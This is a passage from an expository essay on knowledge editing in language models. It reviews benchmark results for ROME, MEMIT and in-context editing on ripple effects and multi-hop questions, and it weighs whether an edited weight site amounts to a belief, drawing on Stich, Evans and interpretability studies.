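A wrong answer is only a ripple failure if the edit worked and the model had the knowledge it needed to draw the conclusion. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted only edits after which the model produced the new object, and only test questions for which it knew the supporting facts before the edit. If an edit gave someone a new mother, for example, they asked about the person's new siblings only if the model could already name that woman's children. For GPT-J, this filter kept about a third of the questions in the recent and random subsets and 76 percent in the popular one.

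They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an older method in which a second network turns training gradients into small edits. They also tried in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and states the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". Some results are below, as percentages of correct answers. LLaMA is a 2023 model, here in its 7-billion-parameter version.

| Criterion | ROME, GPT-J, random facts | ROME, GPT-J, popular facts | ROME, LLaMA, popular facts | In-context, LLaMA, popular facts |
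|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 53.8 | 5.5 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 40.8 | 44.1 | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 49.9 | 21.0 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.8 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 15.2 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 39.4 | 22.3 | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.4 | 49.4 | 81.3 |

Cohen and colleagues give the average accuracy of the weight-editing methods as 38 to 66 percent, although their results include a higher average of 71 percent for ROME on GPT-NeoX with recent facts. These averages combine very easy criteria with very hard ones. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8 percent in every setting, so the edits were not tied to a single name for the subject. For ROME on GPT-J with popular facts, the average drops from 48.4 percent to 23 percent when the aliasing and preservation criteria are excluded.

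Logical generalization is 53.8 percent for random facts and 5.5 percent for popular ones, an especially wide gap. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular subject has more consequences. Wikidata has about 115 facts about the average subject in the popular subset, compared with 13 in the random one. If they are right, the Eiffel Tower is a hard case, because a model's training text probably contains a great deal that connects it with Paris.

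The pattern of failures also depends on the editing method. On GPT-2 XL, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39 percent versus 27) but much lower on the two kinds of composition (17 and 14 percent, versus 38 on both for ROME). Both methods edited the same model, so these differences can't be due only to how that model stored the original facts.

In-context editing did best overall. Averaged over the three subsets, it beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. LLaMA can therefore draw many of these conclusions when the new fact is in its prompt, and a general inability to reason can't explain most of its failures after ROME. But the word "Imagine" in the prompt makes this a test of reasoning from a supposition, so a good score doesn't show that the model has acquired a belief.

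The advantage of in-context editing also varies with the model. Cohen and colleagues left GPT-J out of this comparison because too few of its edits met their conditions. *RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-J and found that the same kind of prompt scored 26 percent on RippleEdits, compared with 48 percent for ROME. On Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the prompt scored higher, at 82 percent compared with 69 percent for ROME.

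### What the models answer instead

To find the most common kind of failure, Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 failed test questions for each combination of model and method and sorted the answers by hand into three types. Each type suggests something different about what the edit did. Suppose an edited model places the Tower in Rome but cannot name the river of its city. The old answer, "the Seine", would count as "no effect", a statement that the river is unknown would count as "abstaining", and a wrong object, such as the Danube, or unrelated text would count as "noise".

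| Method and model | Old answer | Abstention | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| ROME, GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| ROME, LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| In-context, GPT-2 XL | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| In-context, GPT-NeoX | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| In-context, LLaMA | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In at least about three quarters of ROME's ripple failures in the sample, the edit removed the old answer to the related question without supplying the right one. At most about a quarter were cases where the model says "Rome" but otherwise goes on as if the Tower were in Paris.

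These percentages probably understate how often edited models keep the old answer when it should change. The sample seems to come from all six criteria, and under preservation and relation specificity the old answer is correct, so failures there can only count as abstention or noise. These two criteria make up between a fifth and a third of the questions in each subset. If they supplied a third of the sampled failures, old answers would still be a minority of ROME's failures on the other four criteria, but at 31 to 41 percent rather than 20.5 to 27 percent.

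After in-context edits, the two larger models mostly declined to answer. Cohen and colleagues noticed the same tendency in GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that they could edit only through its prompt. On a sample of 100 logical generalization questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49 percent of the time and LLaMA 28 percent. The benchmark counts these responses as errors, although declining may be reasonable when the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training.

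### Chains of facts

A multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts, as in "Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" If an edit has moved the tower to Rome, then Rome is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is never mentioned in the question. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark made entirely of such questions, with two, three or four hops. Most of it uses false edits, with one to four edited facts per question. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passes if it answers any one of them correctly.

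Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could state every original fact separately. Even so, the unedited GPT-J answered only 40.5 percent of the multi-hop questions. After editing with ROME it answered 7.4 percent, and after MEMIT 7.0 percent. The edits themselves had mostly worked. With MEMIT, the model recalled 96 percent of the edited facts, and for 91 percent of the questions it could state every fact in the chain when asked for them one at a time. Vicuna-7B fell from 30.2 percent to 6.9 with ROME and 4.9 with MEMIT. (These are corrected figures from September 2024, when the researchers fixed conflicts between facts in the test set.)

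A smaller part of the benchmark uses real changes, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. After this edit, a model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. GPT-J recalled all of these new facts after editing with ROME or MEMIT but correctly answered only 0.3 percent of the multi-hop questions, down from 34.3 percent before editing.

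The scores before and after editing are not quite comparable. An unedited model may have been trained on sentences that mention the prime minister's wife, so it may answer correctly without combining two facts. No such text exists for most of the false edits. The original scores may therefore exaggerate how well the model chained facts, and part of the decline may come from losing answers that the training text stated directly. Still, an edited model that can state every fact in a chain but answers about 7 percent of the questions is clearly not combining those facts well. Zhong and colleagues conclude that editing methods are "hard coding" new facts by changing weights locally, when they should be integrating them with the model's existing knowledge.

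### Does the edited fact come first or later?

The edited fact can occupy different positions in a chain. In "Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?", it is the first hop. The model starts from the Tower, which is in the question, and has to get to Rome and then to the Tiber. The edited fact is a later hop in "In which city is the best-known tower of Gustave Eiffel's company?" The model has to identify the Tower, now the bridge entity, before it can use the edited fact.

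ROME ties its change to the subject's name. A multi-hop question includes that name when the edited fact is the first hop but not when it is a later one, so one might expect later hops to be harder. The main MQuAKE results do not separate the two cases. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates them for a selection of the benchmark's two-hop questions, using ROME on GPT-J and prompting for a direct answer with no reasoning in between.

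| Accuracy after editing layer 5 | Edited fact is the first hop (240 questions) | Edited fact is the second hop (359 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact on its own | 92.5% | 79.7% |
| Unedited fact on its own | 90.8% | 74.9% |
| Two-hop question | 28.3% | 3.9% |

Missing facts explain only part of these failures. In the first column, the model missed one fact in 7.5 percent of cases and the other in 9.2 percent, so it knew both for at least 83 percent of the questions. By the same reasoning, it knew both for at least 54 percent of the questions in the second column, yet it answered only 3.9 percent of that column's questions correctly. One possible reason is that the model identifies the bridge entity only after its computation has passed the edited layer.

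The results on RippleEdits are more mixed. Its two compositionality criteria draw the same distinction, and ROME on GPT-J scored higher on the first hop than on the later hop for popular facts (44 percent against 21), but lower for random facts (41 against 50) and recent ones (30 against 51). Several differences between the benchmarks might explain this. Cohen and colleagues dropped questions that the model could not answer before the edit, and they accepted any answer that contained the right name in its first 20 tokens.

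High scores on later-hop questions are also harder to interpret. The correct answer is "Rome", the word the edit made more likely, whereas a first-hop question requires a different word, "Tiber". He and colleagues report that ROME makes a model too likely to give the edited answer, whatever the question. Such a model could correctly answer the question about Eiffel's company without working out which tower the question refers to. On the questions they tested, however, this tendency was far from enough to make up for the missing inference.

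### The effect of written reasoning

The results so far mostly concern answers that a model gives straight away. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, could help an edited model. Once the model has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the city's name is in the text, and the remaining step is an ordinary question about Rome. In a later-hop question, the first written step can name the Tower, so the next step becomes a direct question about the edited fact.

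Zhong and colleagues found that written reasoning helped edited models but did not close the gap with the unedited model. On the false edits, reasoning raised GPT-J's score from 7.4 to 19.9 percent after editing with ROME, and from 7.0 to 11.8 percent with MEMIT. The unedited model did not benefit, scoring 39.5 percent with reasoning and 40.5 without. On the real changes, MEND improved from 16.0 to 38.2 percent, not far below the unedited model's 46.8 percent with reasoning, while ROME reached only 11.3. Ordinary training on the new facts scored close to zero with or without reasoning.

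Reasoning does not automatically help when the new fact is in the prompt, either. Zhao and colleagues added the instruction "Think step by step" to in-context edits. On the false edits in MQuAKE, GPT-J's score fell from 67 to 59 percent, and Vicuna-7B's stayed at about 20. When they instead gave the models five worked examples, each breaking a question into its separate facts, GPT-J's score rose to 82 percent and Vicuna-7B's to 87. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, so they were much like the test questions. Even a small model can therefore follow the consequences of a new fact when shown how to divide up the question, but the experiment is weaker evidence of what such a model would infer on its own.

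*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of editing a much larger model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters. Almost half of them are in a "conditional memory", a large table of vectors that the model looks up using short sequences of tokens. When the text contains "the Eiffel Tower", for example, the model can retrieve entries for the last two, three or four tokens and feed them into its first layer.

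Their own method, EngramEdit, changes only entries in this table. The model generates several wordings of the fact to be edited, and EngramEdit works out what the memory should supply for each and adjusts the shared entries together. Two simpler methods also train the memory directly, one changing only the entries for the subject's last token and the other changing those for every token in the prompt. The remaining five methods change ordinary weights. Of these, MoEEdit is the closest to ROME. It calculates new MLP weights for a chosen answer and, like AlphaEdit, restricts the directions of the change. Cai and colleagues left out AlphaEdit because its update rule does not directly fit this kind of architecture, though others have tested it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

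The edits from 3,000 MQuAKE questions were applied in batches of 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without written reasoning and then with it.

| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7.9 → 12.6 | 2.1 → 3.6 | 7.8 → 9.7 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 1.6 → 1.1 | 1.7 → 1.0 | 4.5 → 1.8 |
| AdaLoRA (low-rank fine-tuning) | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.6 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
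| UnKE (rewrites weights in one layer) | 4.1 → 5.5 | 4.2 → 4.6 | 6.2 → 9.6 |
| MoEEdit | 3.0 → 0.6 | 2.6 → 0.3 | 3.3 → 0.3 |
| Memory training, subject only | 6.6 → 8.3 | 2.6 → 3.6 | 5.5 → 4.0 |
| Memory training, all tokens | 5.0 → 4.3 | 1.3 → 2.0 | 5.6 → 3.6 |
| EngramEdit | 9.5 → 36.9 | 2.8 → 20.1 | 5.5 → 15.1 |

Without written reasoning, no method, including EngramEdit, reached 10 percent at any length. With reasoning, EngramEdit improved greatly, and fine-tuning and UnKE improved a little. AdaLoRA, MoEEdit and fine-tuning with a limit scored lower with reasoning than without it at every length. Results for the two simpler memory methods were mixed, with higher scores at some lengths and lower scores at others. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, but MoEEdit's declines are not.

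Cai and colleagues attribute their method's gains to its memory. When the model writes an intermediate step that names the subject, those words retrieve the altered entries, and the new fact can guide the next step. This fits the general account of why writing helps, but that account does not explain why MoEEdit got worse. In a separate test on CounterFact, MoEEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one for 99.1 percent of the edited prompts, compared with 99.5 percent for EngramEdit. The two methods differed much more on rewordings not seen during editing, where MoEEdit scored 67 percent and EngramEdit 97. A model that reasons in writing chooses its own words, so an edit that works only for certain wordings may fail in the middle of a chain.

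The comparison also gives no multi-hop scores for the unedited model, so it is unclear how many of these questions LongCat-Flash-Lite could have answered about the original facts. Thousands of accumulated edits may have damaged some models' general ability to reason, which would lower their scores even if they could use each new fact. The best results come from a method that its own developers tested, on an architecture that most language models do not share. Even with that method and written reasoning, the model failed to correctly answer 63 percent of the two-hop questions and 85 percent of the four-hop questions.

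## The view that the edit changed only a retrieval pathway

One explanation for these failures is that the edit did not change a belief. The rewritten weights may only help the model produce a city when the input contains the words "Eiffel Tower", and anything it uses to reason about the Tower may lie elsewhere or not exist. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) come close to this position in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which are complex regularities in the words a model produces, rather than knowledge.

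### The argument in steps

1. The occupant of a belief feeds inference. The model combines its content with other things it has learned and so reaches further conclusions.
2. If an edit gives the occupant new content and leaves the rest of the model alone, those conclusions should change to match.
3. The Eiffel Tower edit changes the content of the edited site from Paris to Rome and leaves the rest of the model alone.
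4. After the edit, the model recalls the new fact, but many of its conclusions stay the same or come out wrong.
5. Therefore, the edited site was not the occupant of the belief about the Tower.

Premise 1 comes from the functional account of belief and premise 4 from the benchmarks. Premise 3 often goes unstated, but the argument depends on it, because if the edit damaged the site, bad inferences after the edit would not be evidence of what the site did before.

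The conclusion leaves open the possibility that the model still believes that the Tower is in Paris because of some other state, or that it never had this belief. It also does not establish that the site is only a retrieval pathway. That would require the further assumption that if weights are not the whole of a belief, they are not part of it.

### Stich on states that fall short of belief

Philosophers already had a category for such states. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls a state subdoxastic if it helps to produce beliefs without being a belief itself. In one of his examples, English speakers can often tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say what is wrong with it. Something in their minds presumably stores information about the rules of grammar, but Stich finds it obvious that ordinary speakers do not believe those rules.

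Beliefs, in contrast, are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that English has a certain rule, and that if it does, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably conclude that he is. A speaker who has never studied grammar may have the same rule stored in his language system, but if he comes to believe the same conditional about Chomsky, he won't draw the conclusion. The stored rule helps him understand sentences and judge whether they are grammatical, but it does not combine with his opinions about linguists.

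On the retrieval view, the edited site is like the speaker's stored rule. It helps the model complete sentences about where the Tower is, but its content does not combine with what the model has learned about Rome. On this view, the weights can still represent the Tower as being in Rome, because for Stich a state represents a fact if some of its causes or effects resemble those of the belief in that fact, however slightly.

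The comparison with grammar is imperfect, however. Stich's second mark of belief is access to consciousness, which he connects with being able to report what one believes. Leaving consciousness aside, the edited fact meets the reporting condition because the model readily states that the Tower is in Rome, whereas speakers cannot report the rules of their grammar.

A closer example from Stich is an experiment by the psychologist E. H. Hess, who showed men two nearly identical photographs of the same person, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched picture more attractive but could not say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked, but Stich denies that they already believed the pupils were larger, because the information was too isolated. A man who also noticed enlarged earlobes in that picture would not have concluded that several features were enlarged. Stich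 suggests that asking him about the pupils would lead him to form a new belief rather than recall an old one.

Something similar may happen when an edited model writes out its reasoning. The site supplies the word "Rome", which the model can use in the next step once it is in the text. This would fit the limited gains from written reasoning that Zhong and colleagues found after ROME edits.

Stich's test also works in the other direction. People can arrive at a belief from many different starting points, such as a friend's testimony or an instrument reading, whereas few if any beliefs can lead by inference to a subdoxastic state. But evidence in a prompt can't change a model's weights, so this half of the test would disqualify every set of weights in the model, edited or not. The case against the edited site in particular therefore has to rest on what the site contributes to.

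### The rat and the generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans made a similar distinction based on action. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, retells his example of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous could avoid it, warn her family about it, feed it to an enemy, or take small daily doses to build up resistance, depending on her other beliefs and on what she wants. The rat only avoids the food, so although we might casually say it believes the food is poisonous, this adds nothing to the description of its habit.

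In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans also proposed the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any other property *G* they can conceive of, and that *b* is *F*, for other things *b* they can think about. Someone who can think that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome must also be able to think that the Eiffel Tower is crowded and that the Louvre is in Rome. The original thought combines the ability to think about the Tower with the ability to think about being in Rome, and the person can use each ability in other thoughts.

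This gives the retrieval view some support. If the edit only attached the output "Rome" to the name "Eiffel Tower", it did not connect the model's general ability to deal with the Tower to its general ability to deal with Rome. But the constraint concerns which thoughts someone can entertain, not which conclusions they draw. An edited model can still process sentences about the Louvre being in Rome, so a ripple failure does not show that the model violates the constraint.

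The constraint can also be read more or less strictly. Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that one has to specify what counts as an ability, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many of the related thoughts a person must be capable of. It is doubtful that normal humans meet the constraint if all three requirements are strict, and it becomes almost trivial if all three are lax. Evans conceded that the constraint may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". *The generality of particular thought* likewise rejects a strong version in favour of a weaker one. Stich's test is more useful here because it is directly about inference.

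### Thibodeau's tests of ROME

Some of the clearest examples for the retrieval view come from informal experiments. In *But is it really in Rome*, Thibodeau (2022) applied ROME mostly to GPT-2 and occasionally to GPT-J, then tried prompts that approached the edited fact from different directions.

| Edited fact | Prompt | Response after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | How to get to the Eiffel Tower | Drive past the Colosseum |
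| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | The name of the famous tower in Rome | The Colosseum |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | The name of the famous tower in Paris | The Eiffel Tower |
| Jeff Bezos's mother tongue is French | The mother tongue of Jeff Bezos | French |
| Jeff Bezos's mother tongue is French | The mother tongue of the founder of Amazon | Spanish |
| Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English | The mother tongue of the lead actress in a film she starred in | French |

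The edit took effect when the prompt contained the subject's name and mostly failed when it did not. In one case, the prompt did not name the Eiffel Tower, but the model called the famous tower in Paris by that name and then immediately added that it was in Rome. Once the model had written the name itself, the edit influenced the text that followed.

A ROME edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome can be expected to fail on prompts that start from Rome or Paris, because those prompts may never produce a key similar to the Tower's. A person who learned that the Tower had moved would not need to learn separately that Rome now had a famous tower.

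Some prompts are better evidence than others. The one about Paris presupposes that Paris has a famous tower, and someone who believed the Eiffel Tower had moved might still give it as the answer, since no other tower there is nearly as famous. The film prompt is also weak, because the film is French and a model could answer "French" without working out who the actress was. The Bezos example is better evidence. The model answered "Spanish", which was neither the old answer nor the new one, so the prompt may not have led the model to Bezos at all.

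Thibodeau also edited GPT-2 to make cheese come from cow's poop instead of cow's milk. The change did not carry over to "fromage", the French word for cheese, which suggested that ROME had edited a word and not a concept. But the edit also made "milk" less likely for "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda", which complicated that interpretation. For "cheese" itself, the log-probability of "milk" fell by 8.13, making it about 3,400 times less likely if the logarithm is natural. For the other cheeses, "milk" remained more likely than the new answer in that comparison, but not with some other editing prompts.

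If an edit makes all cheese come from something other than milk, it should also change cheddar, but an edit to cheddar alone should not affect cheese in general. But in GPT-2, editing "cheddar" had an especially large effect on the other words, including "cheese". How an edit spreads seems to depend on which words are close together in the model's internal space.

These examples are few, and Thibodeau calls the results finicky because the wording of both the editing prompt and the test prompt made a large difference. Niu and colleagues proposed more systematic tests. One checks symmetry in one-to-one relations. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The other checks synonymy, so what holds for "toothache" should also hold for "tooth pain". They report that ROME fails both. The synonym test is cleaner, because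 in the symmetry example "Italy" would still be a defensible answer, since the edit does not change Italy's capital.

Niu and colleagues also examined grammar. They used other researchers' method for finding "knowledge neurons", individual MLP units that supposedly store facts. In BERT, an older language model, the method picked out one unit associated with "this" and "that" and another associated with "these" and "those". So the method also locates grammatical number, which is close to Stich's standard example of information that people do not believe. This undermines the inference that something is knowledge because the method found it in an MLP. But it does not show that facts and grammar have the same status, because one kind of component could store both, just as the brain uses neurons for both beliefs and grammar.

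### Ripples that follow gradients

A larger study looked at what determines where an edit spreads. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed that two facts change together when the model relies on similar weights for both. They measured this overlap using gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list with one number per weight, each giving the rate at which the probability would rise if that weight increased. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for two facts:

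> GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*aₓ* | *qₓ*), ∇*P*(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ))

Here *qₓ* is a question about the fact to be edited and *aₓ* is the model's original answer, while *q*ᵧ and *a*ᵧ are the question and original answer for a related fact. GradSim is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A model with only two weights shows why GradSim might predict ripples. Suppose the gradient for "Paris" as the Tower's city is (0.3, 0.4) and the gradient for "France" as its country is (0.4, 0.3). Their GradSim is 0.24/0.25, or 0.96. A small step along the first gradient, changing the weights by (0.03, 0.04), raises the probability of "Paris" by about 0.025 and that of "France" by about 0.024. An answer with the gradient (−0.4, 0.3) would have a GradSim of 0 with "Paris", and its probability would hardly change, even if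 the two facts were closely connected by logic.

The calculation doesn't guarantee that GradSim will predict ripples after ROME or MEMIT edits, because these methods do not simply take a step along a gradient, and because GradSim compares the old answers while ripple tests concern the new ones. Qin and colleagues tested whether it does, using both methods on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Their questions came mainly from the popular subset of RippleEdits. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and counted how many contained the right one. They also measured how much the edit raised the log-probability of the right answer, both on its own and relative to the rise for the edited fact.

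GradSim correlated positively with the scores across the models, methods and measures, and the highest reported correlation was 0.85. A linear relationship of that strength would account for about 72 percent of the variation in the scores. GradSim did not correlate significantly with scores on the preservation and relation specificity questions, where the answer should stay the same.

These data formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect whether an edit worked at all rather than how far it spread. They also say they have not shown that the relationship is causal.

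Even a strong correlation would not by itself favour the retrieval view, because a belief used in inference would produce one too. If the model infers the Tower's country from its city, the weights that supply the city also affect the answer about the country, so the gradients for the two answers should overlap. The two explanations make different predictions only when the overlap in the weights doesn't match the logical connection between the facts. Qin and colleagues describe three such cases, using the example of an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian.

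- **Negation.** The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar, and the edit raised the probability of the new answer for both almost in proportion.
- **Repeating the new answer.** When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" where "Arabic" was correct. On this question, the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the gradient for the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
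- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a model trained in Chinese and English, edits in one language carried over poorly to the other. GradSim between the two versions of a fact was mostly close to zero.

So an edit can spread to a statement that contradicts it but not to a translation of it. The language result also strengthens the "fromage" example, where GPT-2 might have failed only because it knew little French. The negation result is less decisive, because a model that ignored the word "not" before the edit would fail in the same way afterwards, whatever kind of state the edit had changed.

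*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that edits tend to affect facts with similar embeddings, and that even under the best existing method, 16.51 percent of unrelated facts were severely affected. The detailed results are less clear. They track changes in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a statement is under the model, after 50 or 200 ROME edits. In three of these four comparisons, perplexity changed more for facts directly linked to an edited fact in a database than for those with the most similar embeddings. Similarity inside the model clearly matters, but it isn't obvious that it matters more than an ordinary factual connection.

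### How narrow does a pathway have to be?

Some evidence suggests that the edit is tied to certain words, but other results suggest that it affects more than one kind of prompt. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, edits usually carried over to other names for the subject, and the edited models answered some questions that required combining the new fact with another.

The alias result is only weak evidence against the retrieval view, because a pathway that many different prompts can trigger may still have only one use. A rat that recognises the poisonous food by its smell, colour or taste has several triggers for the same habit, and Evans's point about the rat would still hold. The alias result shows that several names produce similar keys, so the site responds to more than one string of tokens, but it does not show that the model can use the content for different purposes. The correct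 answer to an alias question is also the same word that the edit made more likely.

Compositional questions are harder to explain on this view. GPT-J answered some of He and colleagues' two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop. To get from the Eiffel Tower to the Tiber, a model has to produce something other than the new answer, Rome. The directions that led past the Colosseum are a similar case, since the prompt mentioned neither Rome nor any of its sights, and so is the St. Peter's Basilica sample from Meng and colleagues. If a retrieval pathway makes its content available for only one kind of answer, the edited site is not strictly a retrieval pathway.

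A defender could reply that belief requires much more than this. Stich allows subdoxastic states some inferential connections, but only a "comparatively limited range". He gives no threshold, and *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that people's verbal and non-verbal states both meet such standards imperfectly. If so, showing that the edited site falls short of the ideal isn't enough to rule out belief.

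Comparing results within the same model avoids the need for a threshold. On RippleEdits, LLaMA could use new facts much more widely when they were in its prompt than when ROME wrote them into its weights. GPT-J's results on later hops point the same way. It could usually state both facts separately, but it rarely succeeded when it had to identify the subject before using the edited fact.

Premise 4 is therefore true as a description of what usually happens, but too strong if it means that the edit leaves inference untouched. The edited site makes its content available mainly when the subject's name, or something the model treats like the name, appears in the text. The content then supports some further conclusions, but far fewer than the same model can draw. On Lewis's account, a state can be a belief if it plays most of the role of a belief, and the edited site falls well short of that.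 The evidence gives good support to the claim that the site alone does not occupy that role, if the other premises hold, but much less to the claim that the site has no part in the belief.

### Where the other views disagree

Each of the other four readings rejects a different part of the argument. If beliefs belong to the whole model, premise 1 is wrong because no belief is held in a part small enough to edit separately. Those who think the test demands too much coherence reject premise 2, since people also change their minds about a fact without working out everything that follows. A third group rejects premise 3 because they think the edit writes a malformed state into the site, so the failures may reveal little about the state that was there before.

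The remaining view is that the model stores the fact in several places. If so, the edited site may have been one part of the belief rather than just a retrieval pathway, while other parts that the edit did not reach kept supplying Paris whenever the model had to reason about the Tower.

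## The view that the fact is stored in several places

On this view, the model's belief about the Tower consists of several states in different layers, and a ripple failure shows only that the edit didn't change all of them. If so, researchers should be able to find the old content outside the edited layers, and rewriting it there should repair many of the missing inferences.

### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

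*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* compared tracing with editing by averaging over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compares them one fact at a time, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, the researchers restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded what fraction of the lost probability came back. They also edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers in turn, and gave each edit a rewrite score:

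> rewrite score = (*p*′ − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit, and *p*′ is its probability afterwards. A score of 1 means the edit raised this probability as far as possible.

If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in layers where tracing finds a large effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to score slightly lower where the tracing effect was larger. In most layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone for 1.6 percent, and the two together for 94.8 percent.

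Tracing may have predicted ROME's success poorly partly because there was little variation within a layer to predict. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. But the results were much the same with other measures of success, other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact. Across four such tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation.

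For many of the facts, tracing effects peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example at layers 16 to 20, yet edits to the usual layers still worked. The paper's tentative explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to, and that an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute. The old fact would then not appear in the model's answer to the editing prompt, but it could reappear on a prompt whose answer depends less on the edited layer.

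This makes it possible that the fact is stored in several places, but doesn't establish it. The experiment measured whether edits took effect, not what remained of the original fact afterward, and tracing shows where activations carry information, which may differ from where weights store it. He and colleagues looked more directly for remnants of the original fact. After ROME edits, the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 46 percent of cases. That is weak evidence that the fact remained, since "Paris" might rank highly in any sentence about the location of a famous building.

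### How a question gets around the edit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, explain how old content could survive and produce wrong answers. They take an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. On their account, this happens as follows:

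1. The direct question contains the word "Spain". MLPs in the early layers take the vector at that word and add facts about Spain, including its capital. The edit rewrote these layers, so they now supply Hartford.
2. The question about Picasso does not contain "Spain". The early layers process Picasso's name, which produces a different key, so the edit has little or no effect.
3. By the middle layers, the model has identified the country as Spain, and this information has reached the last word of the question.
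4. MLPs in later layers use it to look up the capital. Nobody edited those layers, so they supply Madrid.

A model runs through its layers only once for each token it produces. By the time it identifies Spain in the middle layers, it has already passed the layers that now contain Hartford. The same would apply to a question about which city Gustave Eiffel's best-known tower is in.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) give independent evidence that models answer two-hop questions in this order. They studied six unedited models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To reduce lucky guesses, they dropped prompts that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". They then copied the vector at "Imagine" into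 a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represents.

The models named the bridge entity in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the original prompt correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at around layer 8 on average, and the final answer became readable at the last word of the prompt at around layer 17. Further tests, such as blocking attention between the last word and the word where the bridge entity was readable, suggested that the information moved to the last word mostly in the middle layers.

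Zhang and colleagues looked for the same sequence in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They applied the model's final prediction step to the vector at the last word of the prompt after each layer, to see which words that vector already made likely. On two-hop prompts, the unnamed subject (Spain, in the example) peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. On direct questions about the same facts, the subject had no such peak. These layers are later than those for the bridge entity in LLaMA because they were measured at the last word of the prompt, which the information must first reach.

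They also altered the vector in layers 17 to 19 so that it no longer favoured the unnamed subject, and the probability of the correct answer fell clearly. Doing the same with an unrelated word had no significant effect. A similar intervention on the MLPs had an effect in layers 17 to 21, and they conclude that these MLPs look up the answer. This conclusion is less secure because the test, as they describe it, alters an MLP's output and then reads the answer from that same output. A drop might only mean that the directions for "Spain" and "Madrid" overlap.

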